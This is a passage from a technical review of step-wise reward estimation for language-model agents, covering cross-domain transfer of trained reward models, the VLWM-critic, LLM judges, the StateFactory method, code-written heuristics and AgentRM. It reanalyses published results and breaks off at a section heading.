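The WebShop model transfers worst. Its distance is 0.707 on AlfWorld and TextWorld and 0.706 on BlocksWorld, so its scores there are virtually uncorrelated with progress. The ScienceWorld model also gets 0.706 on BlocksWorld. These four results are oddly close to exactly zero correlation. If the scores were random noise, some pairs of runs would correlate positively and others negatively by chance, and the average distance for short runs would be nearer 0.70.

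A possible reason is that the models give almost every step in these domains the same score and the evaluation code records the undefined correlation as zero. This is a guess from the numbers, and the raw scores would show whether it is right. If the score were constant, every command would tie, so the reward would neither mislead nor help an agent that ranks commands by it.

The best transfer by far is from AlfWorld to TextWorld, where the error is 0.414, which is 0.122 lower than the baseline. One possible reason is that the two environments share software. Shridhar and colleagues built AlfWorld by extending the TextWorld engine, although they wrote new sentence templates. The wording is still nearly the same: an AlfWorld agent reads that it has picked up the potato from the countertop, and a TextWorld agent reads that it has picked up the keycard from the ground. Both environments also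 use commands like "take" and "open".

But the shared engine can't fully explain why the AlfWorld model works in TextWorld, because the TextWorld model gets only 0.523 on AlfWorld, against 0.532 for the baseline. The way goals are written may also matter, though no experiment has tested this. Many TextWorld goals in the benchmark list the steps, such as lifting a keycard, taking a knife and placing it on a board. An AlfWorld goal usually gives only the result, such as a hot potato on the table. A model that has learned to fill in missing steps can still use a list, but one that has learned to check listed steps gets little help from AlfWorld's goals.

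### How much worse is "138% worse"?

Shen and colleagues summarise these results as an average 138% increase in error when a model is used in an unseen domain. None of the obvious calculations from the table gives that number. The simplest, dividing the average error in new domains (0.600) by the average error in the training domain (0.287), gives an increase of 109%.

Another method is to calculate the increase for each model first:

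| Model | Error at home | Average error in the other four domains | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld | 0.212 | 0.543 | 156% |
| ScienceWorld | 0.305 | 0.613 | 101% |
| WebShop | 0.242 | 0.686 | 183% |
| BlocksWorld | 0.472 | 0.545 | 15% |
| TextWorld | 0.203 | 0.616 | 203% |

These increases average 132%. Grouping by test domain instead, and comparing the four models trained elsewhere with the one trained in that domain, gives 128%. The closest result to 138% is 140%, which comes from comparing the models trained elsewhere with the all-domains model in each test domain. That would be an odd way to measure how much worse a model does outside its training domain, since it compares two different models.

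There doesn't seem to be a corrected table. Shen and colleagues' project page has the same figures to the third decimal place, and their abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning gives no new figures for these models. The published percentage may come from unrounded or earlier results, or from an arithmetic error.

Adding 138% to the average home error would give 0.683, which corresponds to almost no correlation. The actual average error of 0.600 is still bad, but it corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.27, compared with 0.82 in the home domain. Some of what the models learned carries over, though in most cases too little to be useful.

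Any such percentage is also a poor way to compare models, because a reward model that was useless in all five domains would have an increase of 0%. The TextWorld model has the largest increase partly because it performs better in its own domain than the other models do in theirs, and the BlocksWorld model has the smallest because it performs poorly in every domain.

### A critic trained on videos

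*Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* (Chen, Moutakanni and colleagues, 2025) introduced VLWM-critic as part of a planning system for assistants that help people with practical tasks such as cooking. The system takes a video of someone starting a task, generates several possible plans in text, and predicts how each action would change the situation. The critic, a language model based on Llama-3.2-1B, then assigns each plan a cost, and the system chooses the plan with the lowest cost. A lower cost means better progress, so the scale is the reverse of a reward scale.

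Nobody had to label progress for the critic's main training data. Chen and colleagues started from part of a known sequence, such as the first steps of cooking eggs with tomatoes, and altered it in three ways:

- They added the real next steps, which should lower the cost.
- They added steps from an unrelated task, which should raise it.
- They shuffled the steps, which should also raise it.

They then trained the critic to put the two versions in each comparison in the right order, with this loss:

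$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; 1 + C_{\text{better}} - C_{\text{worse}}\big)^2 + 0.01\,\big(C_{\text{better}}^2 + C_{\text{worse}}^2\big)$$

The published equation has a minus sign in front of the first term. That must be a misprint, because it would reward the critic for getting the order wrong.

If the better sequence has a cost of 0.2 and the worse one 0.5, the first term is $0.7^2$, or 0.49. This term falls to zero once the gap between the costs reaches 1, so training does not keep pushing the critic to widen the gap, whereas it did for the models that Shen and colleagues trained. The second term pulls all costs towards zero, which fixes the constant. Neither term determines the spacing between consecutive steps.

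The critic's training data were much more varied than those of any single-domain model in RewardPrediction. They included sequences from instructional web videos, reasoning texts rewritten as actions and states, pairs of better and worse chatbot answers, and questions matched with relevant and irrelevant passages. None came from AlfWorld, ScienceWorld, WebShop, BlocksWorld or TextWorld, so the critic's overall score of 0.738 across these five domains is a transfer result, even though Shen and colleagues list it separately from their own trained models.

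Chen and colleagues had already found that their critic gets weaker on unfamiliar material. In one test, they took a complete plan, added irrelevant steps to the end, and checked whether the cost was lowest exactly where the real plan finished. They compared the critic with off-the-shelf models that measure how similar or relevant two texts are. The best of these in the more distant domains was Qwen3-Reranker-8B, which has about eight times as many parameters:

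| Source of the plans | VLWM-critic | Qwen3-Reranker-8B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional videos, the same kind as in training | 98.4% | 68.0% | 8.9% |
| First-person videos | 92.7% | 65.4% | 8.6% |
| Plans for robots | 72.9% | 65.6% | 12.3% |
| WikiHow articles | 48.3% | 48.3% | 12.2% |

The critic leads by 30 points on familiar material but only ties on WikiHow. Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons, including noisy data and the possibility that the reranker had already seen some of the WikiHow data. They also note that the robot and WikiHow plans list only actions, with no descriptions of how the situation changes. When they removed such descriptions from the video plans, accuracy fell by about 5 points on familiar data, but by 26 points on one set of first-person kitchen videos, from 90.1% to 64.0%.

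AlfWorld and the other environments describe the result of each action in a different form from the critic's training texts. Those texts explain what a change means for the task, for instance that the skillet is hot and so ready for cooking, while AlfWorld may report only that a microwave is closed.

Even on WikiHow, the critic does about four times as well as chance. It also found the correct plan among four options in 45.4% of cases on a separate benchmark whose text differed from its training data, where guessing would give 25%. Its results on RewardPrediction are worse than this would suggest. The second row here converts each published distance to the corresponding correlation, and the third estimates the distance with the opposite sign:

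| | AlfWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop | BlocksWorld | TextWorld | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published distance | 0.823 | 0.673 | 0.636 | 0.663 | 0.896 | 0.738 |
| Correlation | −0.35 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.12 | −0.61 | −0.09 |
| Estimated distance with the sign reversed | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.65 |

A distance of 0.707 means no correlation, and a larger distance means a negative correlation. The critic's distance on TextWorld is above 0.707, so its scores tend to be higher when the agent is further from the goal. An agent that followed such a reward would do worse than one that chose at random. No single-domain model has this problem in any of its 20 transfers.

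A possible cause is that the evaluation treated the critic's cost as a reward. The cost has to be multiplied by −1 before it is compared with the true rewards, and Shen and colleagues don't report whether they did this. But a mix-up seems unlikely, because Delong Chen is a joint first author of both papers.

Reversing the sign wouldn't fix the critic, because neither sign is right in all five domains. TextWorld would improve to about 0.44 and AlfWorld to about 0.57, but the other three domains would move past 0.707. The overall distance would be about 0.65, or a little lower if the results vary a lot between runs, compared with 0.540 for the monotonic baseline.

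If the sign is correct, the AlfWorld result could simply reflect the number of steps taken. A reward that fell with every step would get about 0.85 there. The critic learned to raise its cost as irrelevant steps accumulate, so if it treats nearly every AlfWorld step as irrelevant, its cost will rise as the run goes on. That same falling reward would get about 0.84 on TextWorld, where the critic does worse, at 0.896. The number of steps alone can't explain that, so the critic must also be scoring good steps or good runs below bad ones.

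The uncertainty affects one of the main claims in Shen and colleagues' abstract, that their training-free estimator, StateFactory, has a 60% lower error than VLWM-critic. With the opposite sign, the figure would be about 55%. A more basic problem is that VLWM-critic is a weak baseline. A constant score, if counted as uncorrelated, would also have a lower error than VLWM-critic.

### Limits of the experiment

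The results are good evidence that a small model trained on one domain usually fails in another. They are much weaker evidence about learned reward models in general, because Shen and colleagues didn't train a model on four domains and test it on the fifth. Training on a single domain is close to a worst case for transfer. If a model is trained only on household tasks, its training data can't separate cues that indicate progress from cues that are specific to kitchens. Training on four different domains would penalise at least some of the cues that work in only one.

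The all-domains model has the lowest overall error in the benchmark, 0.282, but it was trained on all five domains, and no result shows how it would do in a sixth. Using each single-domain model only in the domain it was trained on would give an average error nearly as low, 0.287.

The comparison with the specialists gives a hint that training in one domain can help in another. The all-domains model beats the specialist in AlfWorld (0.178 against 0.212), ScienceWorld (0.283 against 0.305) and TextWorld (0.177 against 0.203), even though it was trained for only two passes through its data and those specialists for three passes through theirs. It does worse than the specialist in WebShop (0.285 against 0.242) and slightly worse in BlocksWorld. The first three environments, in which an agent walks around and handles objects, may have something in common that the other two lack. But the number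 of weight updates and the batch sizes also differed, and Shen and colleagues report only one training run per model, so differences of 0.02 or 0.03 could be chance.

VLWM-critic comes closest in the benchmark to testing varied training, and its poor result is weak evidence against the idea that variety is enough. Most of its training data have little to do with an agent acting in an environment, and its negative examples were easier. Chen and colleagues took irrelevant steps from unrelated tasks, so the critic might have to notice that changing a tyre doesn't help with cooking eggs. A random agent in AlfWorld makes mistakes that are harder to spot, because it stays in the right kitchen and opens the right sort of cupboards. The critic also trained on texts of at most 1,536 tokens, less than a fifth of the limit for the other models.

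Shen and colleagues also built their reward models on only one backbone, Qwen2.5-1.5B. A larger model might transfer better because it starts with more knowledge of shops, laboratories and stacks of blocks. The training-free methods in the same benchmark use models with 14 and 20 billion parameters, roughly ten times as many. When they beat a reward model on a domain it wasn't trained on, the reason could be the lack of reward training, the larger model, or both. Testing Qwen2.5-1.5B as an LLM judge without reward training would help to separate these explanations. It would also show whether training on one domain made the model worse at judging the others.

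The training data may also be less varied than the number of pairs suggests. The 35,000 AlfWorld pairs can cover at most the 3,553 tasks in the environment's training set, or about ten pairs per task. The WebShop data may be narrower still. If its expert runs all come from the 711 successful human purchases, and the 300 used for testing were kept out of training, then all the pairs came from 411 shopping trips, about 85 per trip. A model trained on the same number of pairs from more tasks might generalize better, even within one domain.

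Finally, each transfer changes the goals, the commands, the wording of the observations and the source of the expert runs all at once. Developers will often face a smaller change, such as a new type of household task with the same commands. The benchmark doesn't cover this case because its AlfWorld test uses the same six task types as the training set.

Testing a model on a domain left out of its training would not take much compute. The all-domains model took about 20 hours to train on four A100 GPUs. Training five models, each on four of the five domains, would take about 80 hours in total on the same hardware.

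## How can a language model estimate reward without training?

A general-purpose language model was trained on text about kitchens, shops and stacks of blocks, so a developer may be able to get a reward from it without training it on any trajectories. The simplest way is to prompt the model for a score. StateFactory instead has the model describe the situation and the goal, and computes the score by comparing the two descriptions. A developer can also have the model write a program that computes the reward, and then run the program without calling the model again.

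### Asking for a score

Shen and colleagues give the judge model the task and all the actions and observations so far, and ask it to rate the agent's progress as a single integer from 0 to 100. After the agent's next action, the model gets the same prompt with the new action and observation added, and scores the run again. The prompt doesn't include earlier scores, so nothing keeps the scores consistent from step to step. Shen and colleagues also describe a version that keeps a running summary of the world, but they publish no separate results for it.

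The prompt doesn't specify how to count progress. When the potato has just become hot, the benchmark's label is 0.67. A judge could reasonably answer 50, because the potato now meets one of the goal's two conditions, or 80, because only the easy part is left. The EPIC distance penalises uneven spacing, so some of a judge's error may come from a different but defensible way of counting.

Shen and colleagues use two models as judges. For Qwen3-14B, they write two versions of the prompt. One forbids any analysis and tells the model to rely on intuition, and the other asks it to review the history before scoring. The second model, gpt-oss-20b, always reasons before it answers, so they change its reasoning effort from low to medium instead. Lower is better in the results, and the last three rows are for comparison:

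| Method | Overall | AlfWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop | BlocksWorld | TextWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 0.424 | 0.395 | 0.542 | 0.403 | 0.466 | 0.316 |
| Judge, Qwen3-14B, reasoning | 0.349 | 0.370 | 0.371 | 0.356 | 0.436 | 0.211 |
| Judge, gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 0.324 | 0.368 | 0.394 | 0.376 | 0.362 | 0.119 |
| Judge, gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 0.322 | 0.366 | 0.391 | 0.374 | 0.363 | 0.115 |
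| StateFactory, gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 0.297 | 0.285 | 0.288 | 0.286 | 0.427 | 0.201 |
| Model trained on all five domains | 0.282 | 0.178 | 0.283 | 0.285 | 0.489 | 0.177 |
| Monotonic baseline | 0.540 | 0.532 | 0.508 | 0.535 | 0.589 | 0.536 |

Reasoning reduces Qwen3-14B's error by 0.171 in ScienceWorld and 0.105 in TextWorld, but the gain is under 0.05 in the other three domains. More reasoning effort changes gpt-oss-20b's overall error by only 0.002. Either low effort is already enough for this task, or the remaining error comes from something that more thinking doesn't fix, such as how the judge counts progress.

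The judge does best in TextWorld and BlocksWorld, where gpt-oss-20b is more accurate than every trained model in the benchmark, including the ones trained on those same domains. Its advantage may come partly from being a much larger model, but the result shows that an accurate reward in these domains doesn't require reward labels. The judge's TextWorld error of 0.115 is too low to come only from telling an expert run from a random one. That ability alone would give an error of about 0.3 if the benchmark pools each pair of runs, as its baseline scores suggest, so the judge's estimates must also track the individual steps.

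Shen and colleagues attribute the TextWorld result to tasks that resemble a checklist. When a goal lists a keycard to lift, a knife to take and a board to put it on, the judge can tick off each item. They also say that BlocksWorld suits reasoning backwards from the goal. In the other three domains they find the judge's scores "discrete and volatile". Volatility is a reasonable complaint about a model that scores each step afresh, but the complaint about discreteness is weaker because a scale of 0 to 100 is much finer than the six different labels in the potato run.

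### How StateFactory computes a reward

StateFactory estimates an agent's progress by comparing two records, one describing the objects the agent has seen and the other describing what must be true at the end of the task. It uses the language model only to update these records, not to estimate progress directly. A small embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, then measures how closely the records match.

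Each object $e_i$ in a record has an identity $d_i$, such as "potato 1", and a list of attributes:

$$e_i = \big\langle d_i, \{(\alpha_{i,l}, v_{i,l})\} \big\rangle$$

Here $\alpha$ is the name of an attribute, such as "location", and $v$ is its value, such as "on countertop 3". After every action, StateFactory goes through these steps:

1. Extract the state. The language model reads the new observation and lists the relevant objects with their attributes. It has to cite the words in the observation that support each entry. It may not copy anything from the goal record, since an object that exists only in the goal would earn reward before the agent had found it.
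2. Filter and merge. A second prompt removes whatever doesn't matter for the task and combines the rest with the record from earlier steps. If the agent has left the countertop, the potato it saw there stays in the record.
3. Update the goal. A third prompt turns the task into final conditions. The model may include only what the task requires, not the intermediate steps that it works out for itself, so "potato is hot" is allowed and "microwave is open" is not. Later on, it may replace a general name with a particular object, such as "CD" with "cd 1", or add the next part of a task that comes in stages.
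4. Match each goal object to the best candidate in the state.
5. Average the results over all the goal objects.

The first three steps amount to two updates:

$$S_t = F(o_t, a_{t-1}, S_{t-1}, G_{t-1}, g), \qquad G_t = H(o_t, a_{t-1}, S_t, G_{t-1}, g)$$

where $S_t$ is the state record, $G_t$ is the goal record, and $o_t$, $a_{t-1}$ and $g$ are the latest observation, the action that led to it and the task. $F$ stands for the first two prompts and $H$ for the third.

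Step 4 begins with the attributes. The goal might use the word "temperature" where the state record has "heat level". For each attribute name $\alpha_k$ of a goal object $e_k$, StateFactory therefore finds the most similar attribute name in the candidate object $e_i$, and takes the value stored under it, $v_i^*$. It compares the values and averages over the goal object's attributes $A_k$:

$$\psi(e_k, e_i) = \frac{1}{|A_k|} \sum_{(\alpha_k, v_k) \in A_k} \text{sim}(v_k, v_i^*)$$

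It then multiplies the average by the similarity of the two identities and keeps the candidate with the highest product:

$$m_k = \max_{e_i \in S_t} \; \text{sim}(d_k, d_i) \cdot \psi(e_k, e_i)$$

The reward is the mean of these products over all $n$ goal objects:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_n}{n}$$

Two texts have high similarity when their embeddings point in nearly the same direction. Multiplying by the identity similarity keeps the reward below its maximum when the object is wrong, even if its attributes are right.

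### The potato task with invented numbers

For the task "put a hot potato in diningtable", the goal record has one object, the potato, with two attributes: its temperature is hot and its location is on the dining table. The similarity values in this example are invented to show the arithmetic.

When the agent has just heated the potato, the state record contains "potato 1" with the temperature "hot" and the location "in the agent's hand". The identities match at 1.0. The temperatures match at 1.0, but the locations match at only 0.3. The attribute average is (1.0 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.65, and multiplying it by the identity similarity of 1.0 leaves it unchanged.

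Suppose a hot mug is already on the dining table. Both of its attributes match perfectly, but a mug isn't much like a potato, so its identity similarity is 0.3 and the product is also 0.3. StateFactory keeps the potato because it scores higher. The goal has only one object, so there is nothing to average, and the reward is the potato's score, 0.65.

The whole run, without the mug, might look like this:

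| Step | What the record says about the potato | Temperature match | Location match | Reward | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | on countertop 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 1 | in the agent's hand | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 2 | in the agent's hand | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | hot, in the agent's hand | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 4 | hot, in the agent's hand | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
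| 5 | hot, on diningtable 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | hot, on diningtable 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The reward drops when the agent picks up the potato, because being on a countertop is more similar to being on a table than being in a hand is. The real embedding model may not behave this way, but the formulas allow it. Walking to the microwave or the table gives no reward, because the goal record contains only final conditions.

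The formula also can't account for a missing attribute. In the first three temperature matches, the record has no temperature yet, so the most similar attribute name is "location", and StateFactory compares "hot" with "on countertop 3". The hot mug would be a problem here too, because its 0.30 is higher than the cold potato's 0.25 at steps 1 and 2.

The method could also overestimate reward on tasks with two similar objects. It matches each goal object to its best candidate independently, so if the task is to put two bars of soap in a cabinet, it could count the first bar placed there as both.

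Even so, these invented rewards would score well. Their EPIC distance is 0.22 on this run alone, and 0.12 on the pair of runs if the random run gets a reward of 0 at every step. StateFactory averages 0.285 in AlfWorld, so its real rewards must be noisier than these.

Shen and colleagues publish one trace of real rewards, for the task of looking at a CD under a desk lamp. The reward rises by 0.29 when the agent first sees the CD, by 0.02 when it finds the lamp, and by 0.22 when it switches the lamp on. The largest gain, 0.31, comes when the agent walks back to the desk where the CD is. That action doesn't move either object or change the goal record, so the formulas alone don't explain the jump. The agent then wanders for three steps before it picks up the CD, which raises the reward by only 0.12.

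### Where StateFactory wins and loses

StateFactory's overall error is 0.297, 8% lower than the best judge's 0.322. These errors correspond to correlations with the true rewards of roughly 0.82 and 0.79. StateFactory's error is lower by 0.08 to 0.10 in AlfWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop, while the judge's is lower by 0.064 in BlocksWorld and 0.086 in TextWorld. The judge's lead in TextWorld is about as large as StateFactory's in WebShop, though Shen and colleagues call the judge's advantage slight.

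The model trained on all five domains scores 0.282 overall, only slightly better than StateFactory. It matches StateFactory in ScienceWorld and WebShop and is less accurate in BlocksWorld, so its advantage comes mostly from AlfWorld.

BlocksWorld is a poor fit for any method that measures resemblance to the goal. In the three-block task described earlier, no goal relation holds until the sixth of the eight moves. A reward equal to the fraction of goal relations that hold would be 0 for five moves, then 0.5 for two, then 1. Its EPIC distance on this run would be 0.28, even if every observation were interpreted correctly. A judge doesn't have this problem because it can work out how many moves are left.

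Shen and colleagues' project page also shows StateFactory run on captions from instructional videos, including one about making French toast, but gives no scores.

### What each part adds

To find out which parts of the object records matter, Shen and colleagues replace the records with simpler descriptions. In the simplest version, the embedding model compares the raw observation with the goal. In the next, the language model rewrites the observation as a list of relevant sentences. It then groups the sentences by object, and in the full version it splits each object into attributes.

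| State description | AlfWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop | BlocksWorld | TextWorld | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Filtered sentences | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Sentences grouped by object | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Objects with attributes | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Filtering brings the largest improvement. An AlfWorld observation can list many items on a countertop, and the one fact that matters barely affects the embedding of the whole text. Grouping by object lowers the overall error by a further 0.08, but about two-thirds of that reduction comes from BlocksWorld, and AlfWorld gets slightly worse. Splitting objects into attributes helps in every domain, most of all in WebShop. Shen and colleagues give the example of a blue mug on a table. If one embedding represents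 both its colour and its location, the colour makes it harder to detect that the mug has moved.

The 0.88 for raw text in BlocksWorld corresponds to a correlation of about −0.55, so the reward usually falls as the agent gets closer to its goal. This may be because descriptions of stacked blocks resemble the goal, and the expert has to take the stacks apart first, while a random agent leaves most of them standing.

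Misread goals seem to cause little of the error. When Shen and colleagues replace the goal record with the final state of the expert's run, the overall error falls only from 0.30 to 0.28. In BlocksWorld it falls from 0.43 to 0.40, so most of the error there has another cause, which fits the argument about dismantled stacks.

The choice of embedding model matters. Shen and colleagues test five by measuring how often each one places a statement closer to a paraphrase than to a distractor. For "the apple is sliced", the paraphrase might be "slices of apple are present" and the distractor "the apple is whole".

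| Embedding model | Accuracy on paraphrases | StateFactory's overall error |
|---|---|---|
| nli-distilroberta-base-v2 | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| embedding-gemma-300m | 0.67 | 0.45 |

The paper's conclusion that higher accuracy strictly goes with lower error is too strong. The most accurate model doesn't have the lowest error, and the pattern depends mainly on embedding-gemma-300m, which is far worse than the other models on both measures.

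Shen and colleagues chose the embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 because it did best in this comparison, which uses the benchmark's own domains. StateFactory would tie with the best judge if it used all-mpnet-base-v2 and fall slightly behind with bge-base-en-v1.5. Its lead of 0.025 is therefore no larger than the effect of choosing one good embedding model over another.

In the by-domain figures, three of the five embedding models have identical errors to two decimal places in AlfWorld, ScienceWorld, WebShop and TextWorld, and differ only in BlocksWorld. Different models would rarely agree so closely. Shen and colleagues may have rerun only BlocksWorld for some of them, though this is a guess.

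Embedding similarity can also serve as a training signal. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trains models to predict what an environment will do next, and rewards each prediction based on how close its embedding is to that of the text the environment actually returns. On AlfWorld and a customer-service benchmark, this reward was harder for the model to exploit than an LLM judge's score. However, the reward measures whether a prediction is right, not whether the agent is getting closer to a goal.

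### The same backbone for both methods

StateFactory's advantage over the judge depends on the language model underneath:

| Backbone | Judge | StateFactory |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 0.424 | 0.58 (reasoning setting not stated) |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning | 0.349 | – |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 0.324 | 0.36 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 0.322 | 0.30 |

With Qwen3-14B, StateFactory is less accurate than the judge in all five domains, even when the judge isn't allowed to reason. It also does worse than the monotonic baseline (0.540). StateFactory scores 0.55 with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.41 with the version that reasons, but it is still less accurate than the 14-billion-parameter judge with reasoning.

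StateFactory has a lower error than the judge only with gpt-oss-20b at medium reasoning effort. Going from low to medium effort lowers StateFactory's error by 0.06 and the judge's by 0.002. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that StateFactory will keep improving as models get better, and they may be right. But they report no results at high effort, and they tested both methods with models far smaller than the strongest ones now available. A stronger model could widen StateFactory's lead, or it could be a good enough judge to make StateFactory's extra steps unnecessary.

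The reversal may be partly because StateFactory's mistakes last longer. If a weak model records that the potato is on the wrong countertop, the next step starts from that record, whereas a judge that misreads one step gets the full history again at the next. StateFactory's prompts are also long and strict, and the goal prompt contradicts itself by requiring every part of a staged task at the start while also letting the model add later parts as it goes. A weaker model is more likely to fail to follow such instructions. Measuring how often the records are wrong with each backbone would settle this, but nobody has done so.

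The comparison at medium effort isn't quite even either, because StateFactory uses three prompts per step and the judge uses one. Averaging three judge scores per step would make the comparison fairer and should reduce some of the volatility that Shen and colleagues criticise.

### Having the model write the reward as code

A program gives the same answer every time and takes almost no compute to run, so some researchers use a language model only to write the reward function. This approach began in robotics. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 an instruction such as "push the chair to the marked position" and a description of the simulator as Python classes. GPT-4 wrote a function that scored every moment of an attempt, and the researchers trained a robot on it. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, the robot learned about as well as it did with expert-written reward code,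 or better. Running the code and returning any error messages to GPT-4 cut the share of faulty programs from 10% to nearly zero.

The simulator could give the program the chair's exact position. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, points out that reward code always needs this kind of symbolic description of the environment. An agent in AlfWorld receives sentences, so somebody has to turn them into variables first. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) instead criticizes early systems for writing one reward function for the whole task, which made the code complicated and often required human feedback or a long search. Its method splits the task into short subtasks and writes a reward function for each.

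Classical planning avoids the translation problem because PDDL already lists the facts. Planners use a heuristic, a function that estimates how many actions remain. It is like a step-wise reward with the sign reversed, since lower values are better. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked a language model to write 25 Python heuristics per domain and kept the one that solved the most training tasks. The heuristics that DeepSeek R1 wrote solved 373 of 720 test tasks, at a cost of about 77 cents per domain. FF, a standard general-purpose heuristic, solved 243 in the same planner.

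Their BlocksWorld heuristic adds 1 for every block in the wrong place, plus 2 for each block on top of it. In the task where red starts on orange on blue, the initial value is 6, from 1 for red and 5 for blue, which has two blocks above it. Once all the blocks are on the table, the value is 2. The heuristic's value therefore reflects the progress made by taking the stack apart, which a comparison with the goal can't do. Treated as a reward over the eight moves, the heuristic has an EPIC distance of 0.16 from the labels, compared with 0.28 for counting goal relations.

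A good estimate can still leave an agent stuck. *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp, 2026) gives an example with two stacks of two blocks, where the task is to swap the top blocks. The first heuristic written by Gemini 3.1 Pro estimates 4 remaining actions at the start and 5 after the agent lifts either block, so every possible move appears to lead away from the goal. The researchers' program finds such positions automatically and sends them back to the model. Gemini then rewrote the heuristic to account for each block being in the other's way. This raised the estimate at the start to 6, so lifting a block now lowered the estimate.

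The repair loop continues until every position that the agent can reach by improving moves has at least one further improving move. On average it needed 3.4 programs per domain instead of 25. An agent that always took an improving move, without search, solved about 623 of 900 test tasks. Using the same model, the earlier method solved 573 with search and 430 without it. In BlocksWorld, however, the earlier method's heuristic solved all 90 tasks without search, against about 77 for the repaired one. Still, the property that Pereira and colleagues check is close to what an agent needs to choose its next command, and an EPIC distance on recorded runs hardly tests it.

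When there is no formal description, a language model can write one too. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind have a model turn a game's written rules into a Python simulator and write functions that estimate how good a position is. Tree search then uses both. They apply the method to ten games, including four newly invented ones that the model can't have read about.

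The closest successor in these text domains, *From History to State* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), comes from a different group. It uses a tracker, a program that reads each AlfWorld, WebShop or ScienceWorld observation with fixed parsing rules and records facts such as what the agent is holding and which subgoal comes next. GPT-5.5 drafted reward rules based on those facts, and the researchers checked them by hand. After that, scoring uses no language model. In AlfWorld, an agent earns 1.0 for advancing to the next subgoal, 0.5 for placing an object correctly and 3.0 for finishing, and loses 0.1 for revisiting a location. These rewards are for single actions and don't estimate closeness to the goal, so they aren't directly comparable with the scores in RewardPrediction.

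Step-wise rewards from the rules improved an agent's training in WebShop only modestly. The agent bought exactly the right product in 76.8% of tasks when trained with these rewards, and in 72.2% when trained only on the final result. Each set of rules applies to one family of tasks, so a new domain needs a new tracker.

To test whether a language model could take over that work as well, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write a complete WebShop tracker and its reward rules from the shop's public interface and some expert runs. An agent trained only to imitate experts did about equally well with the generated tracker (61.2%) and the manual one (62.2%). After reinforcement learning, the agent with the generated tracker and rewards reached 65.8%, which was 11 points below the agent with the manual tracker and step-wise rewards, and also below the agent with the manual tracker but no step-wise rewards.

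## Which learned reward models carry over to unseen tasks?

The reward models that Shen and colleagues trained on one domain mostly failed in the other four, but some learned reward models help on unseen tasks. The main example is AgentRM, an 8-billion-parameter model that Xia and colleagues trained on WebShop, AlfWorld and ScienceWorld and tested on six other tasks. An agent averaged 56.7 out of 100 on those six when it made five attempts at each and AgentRM chose one, compared with 47.0 for a single attempt without a reward model.

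### Labels from tree search

Xia and colleagues used a quarter of the available expert runs to teach Llama-3-8B the three training tasks by imitation. They then let this agent explore about 12,000 other task instructions, which required no expert runs.

The agent explores each task with 40 rounds of Monte Carlo tree search. In each round, it samples five next actions, merges any duplicates and plays on once from each new state. The final scores then update the value $V$ of the earlier states:

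$$V \leftarrow \frac{V \cdot N + \sum_{i=1}^{k} V_i}{N + k}$$

$N$ is the number of earlier visits to the state, and $V_1$ to $V_k$ are the values of the $k$ new states. Say a state has a value of 0.5 after four visits, and the agent tries three new actions there. If two lead to success and one to failure, the new value is (0.5 × 4 + 2) / 7, or about 0.57.

States with fewer than three visits are too noisy to use, so the researchers drop them. The rest become training labels, up to 353,000 of them. The reward model is another copy of Llama-3-8B with an output layer for a single number, and training minimises the squared error between its prediction $\hat{V}$ and the label:

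$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{t=1}^{M} \big(\hat{V}(s_t) - V(s_t)\big)^2$$

where $M$ is the number of labelled states. Unlike the ranking loss in RewardPrediction, this loss determines the scale and spacing of the scores. A model that predicts 0.9 for a state worth 0.6 pays a penalty even if it ranks every state correctly.

### Two cheaper alternatives

Xia and colleagues call this method explicit reward modelling, and they compare it with an implicit reward model that needs no labels for individual steps. For the implicit model, the agent makes 16 complete attempts at each training task, and the only label is the final result. Training adjusts a language model $\pi_\theta$ until the following quantity matches that result:

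$$r = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\text{run})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{run})}$$

$\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, and $\beta$ is 0.05. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its actions, so the logarithm splits into one term per action:

$$r_t = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(\text{action } t \text{, given the run so far}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{the same})\big]$$

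If training raises the probability of "heat potato 1" from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward for that step is 0.05 × log 3, or about 0.055. These step rewards are a by-product of learning to predict the outcome.

The other alternative is an LLM judge, also based on Llama-3-8B, with no reward training. It gets all five attempts in one prompt and must return the number of the best one. It doesn't score them, because several attempts could get the same score.

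### Results on the six held-out tasks

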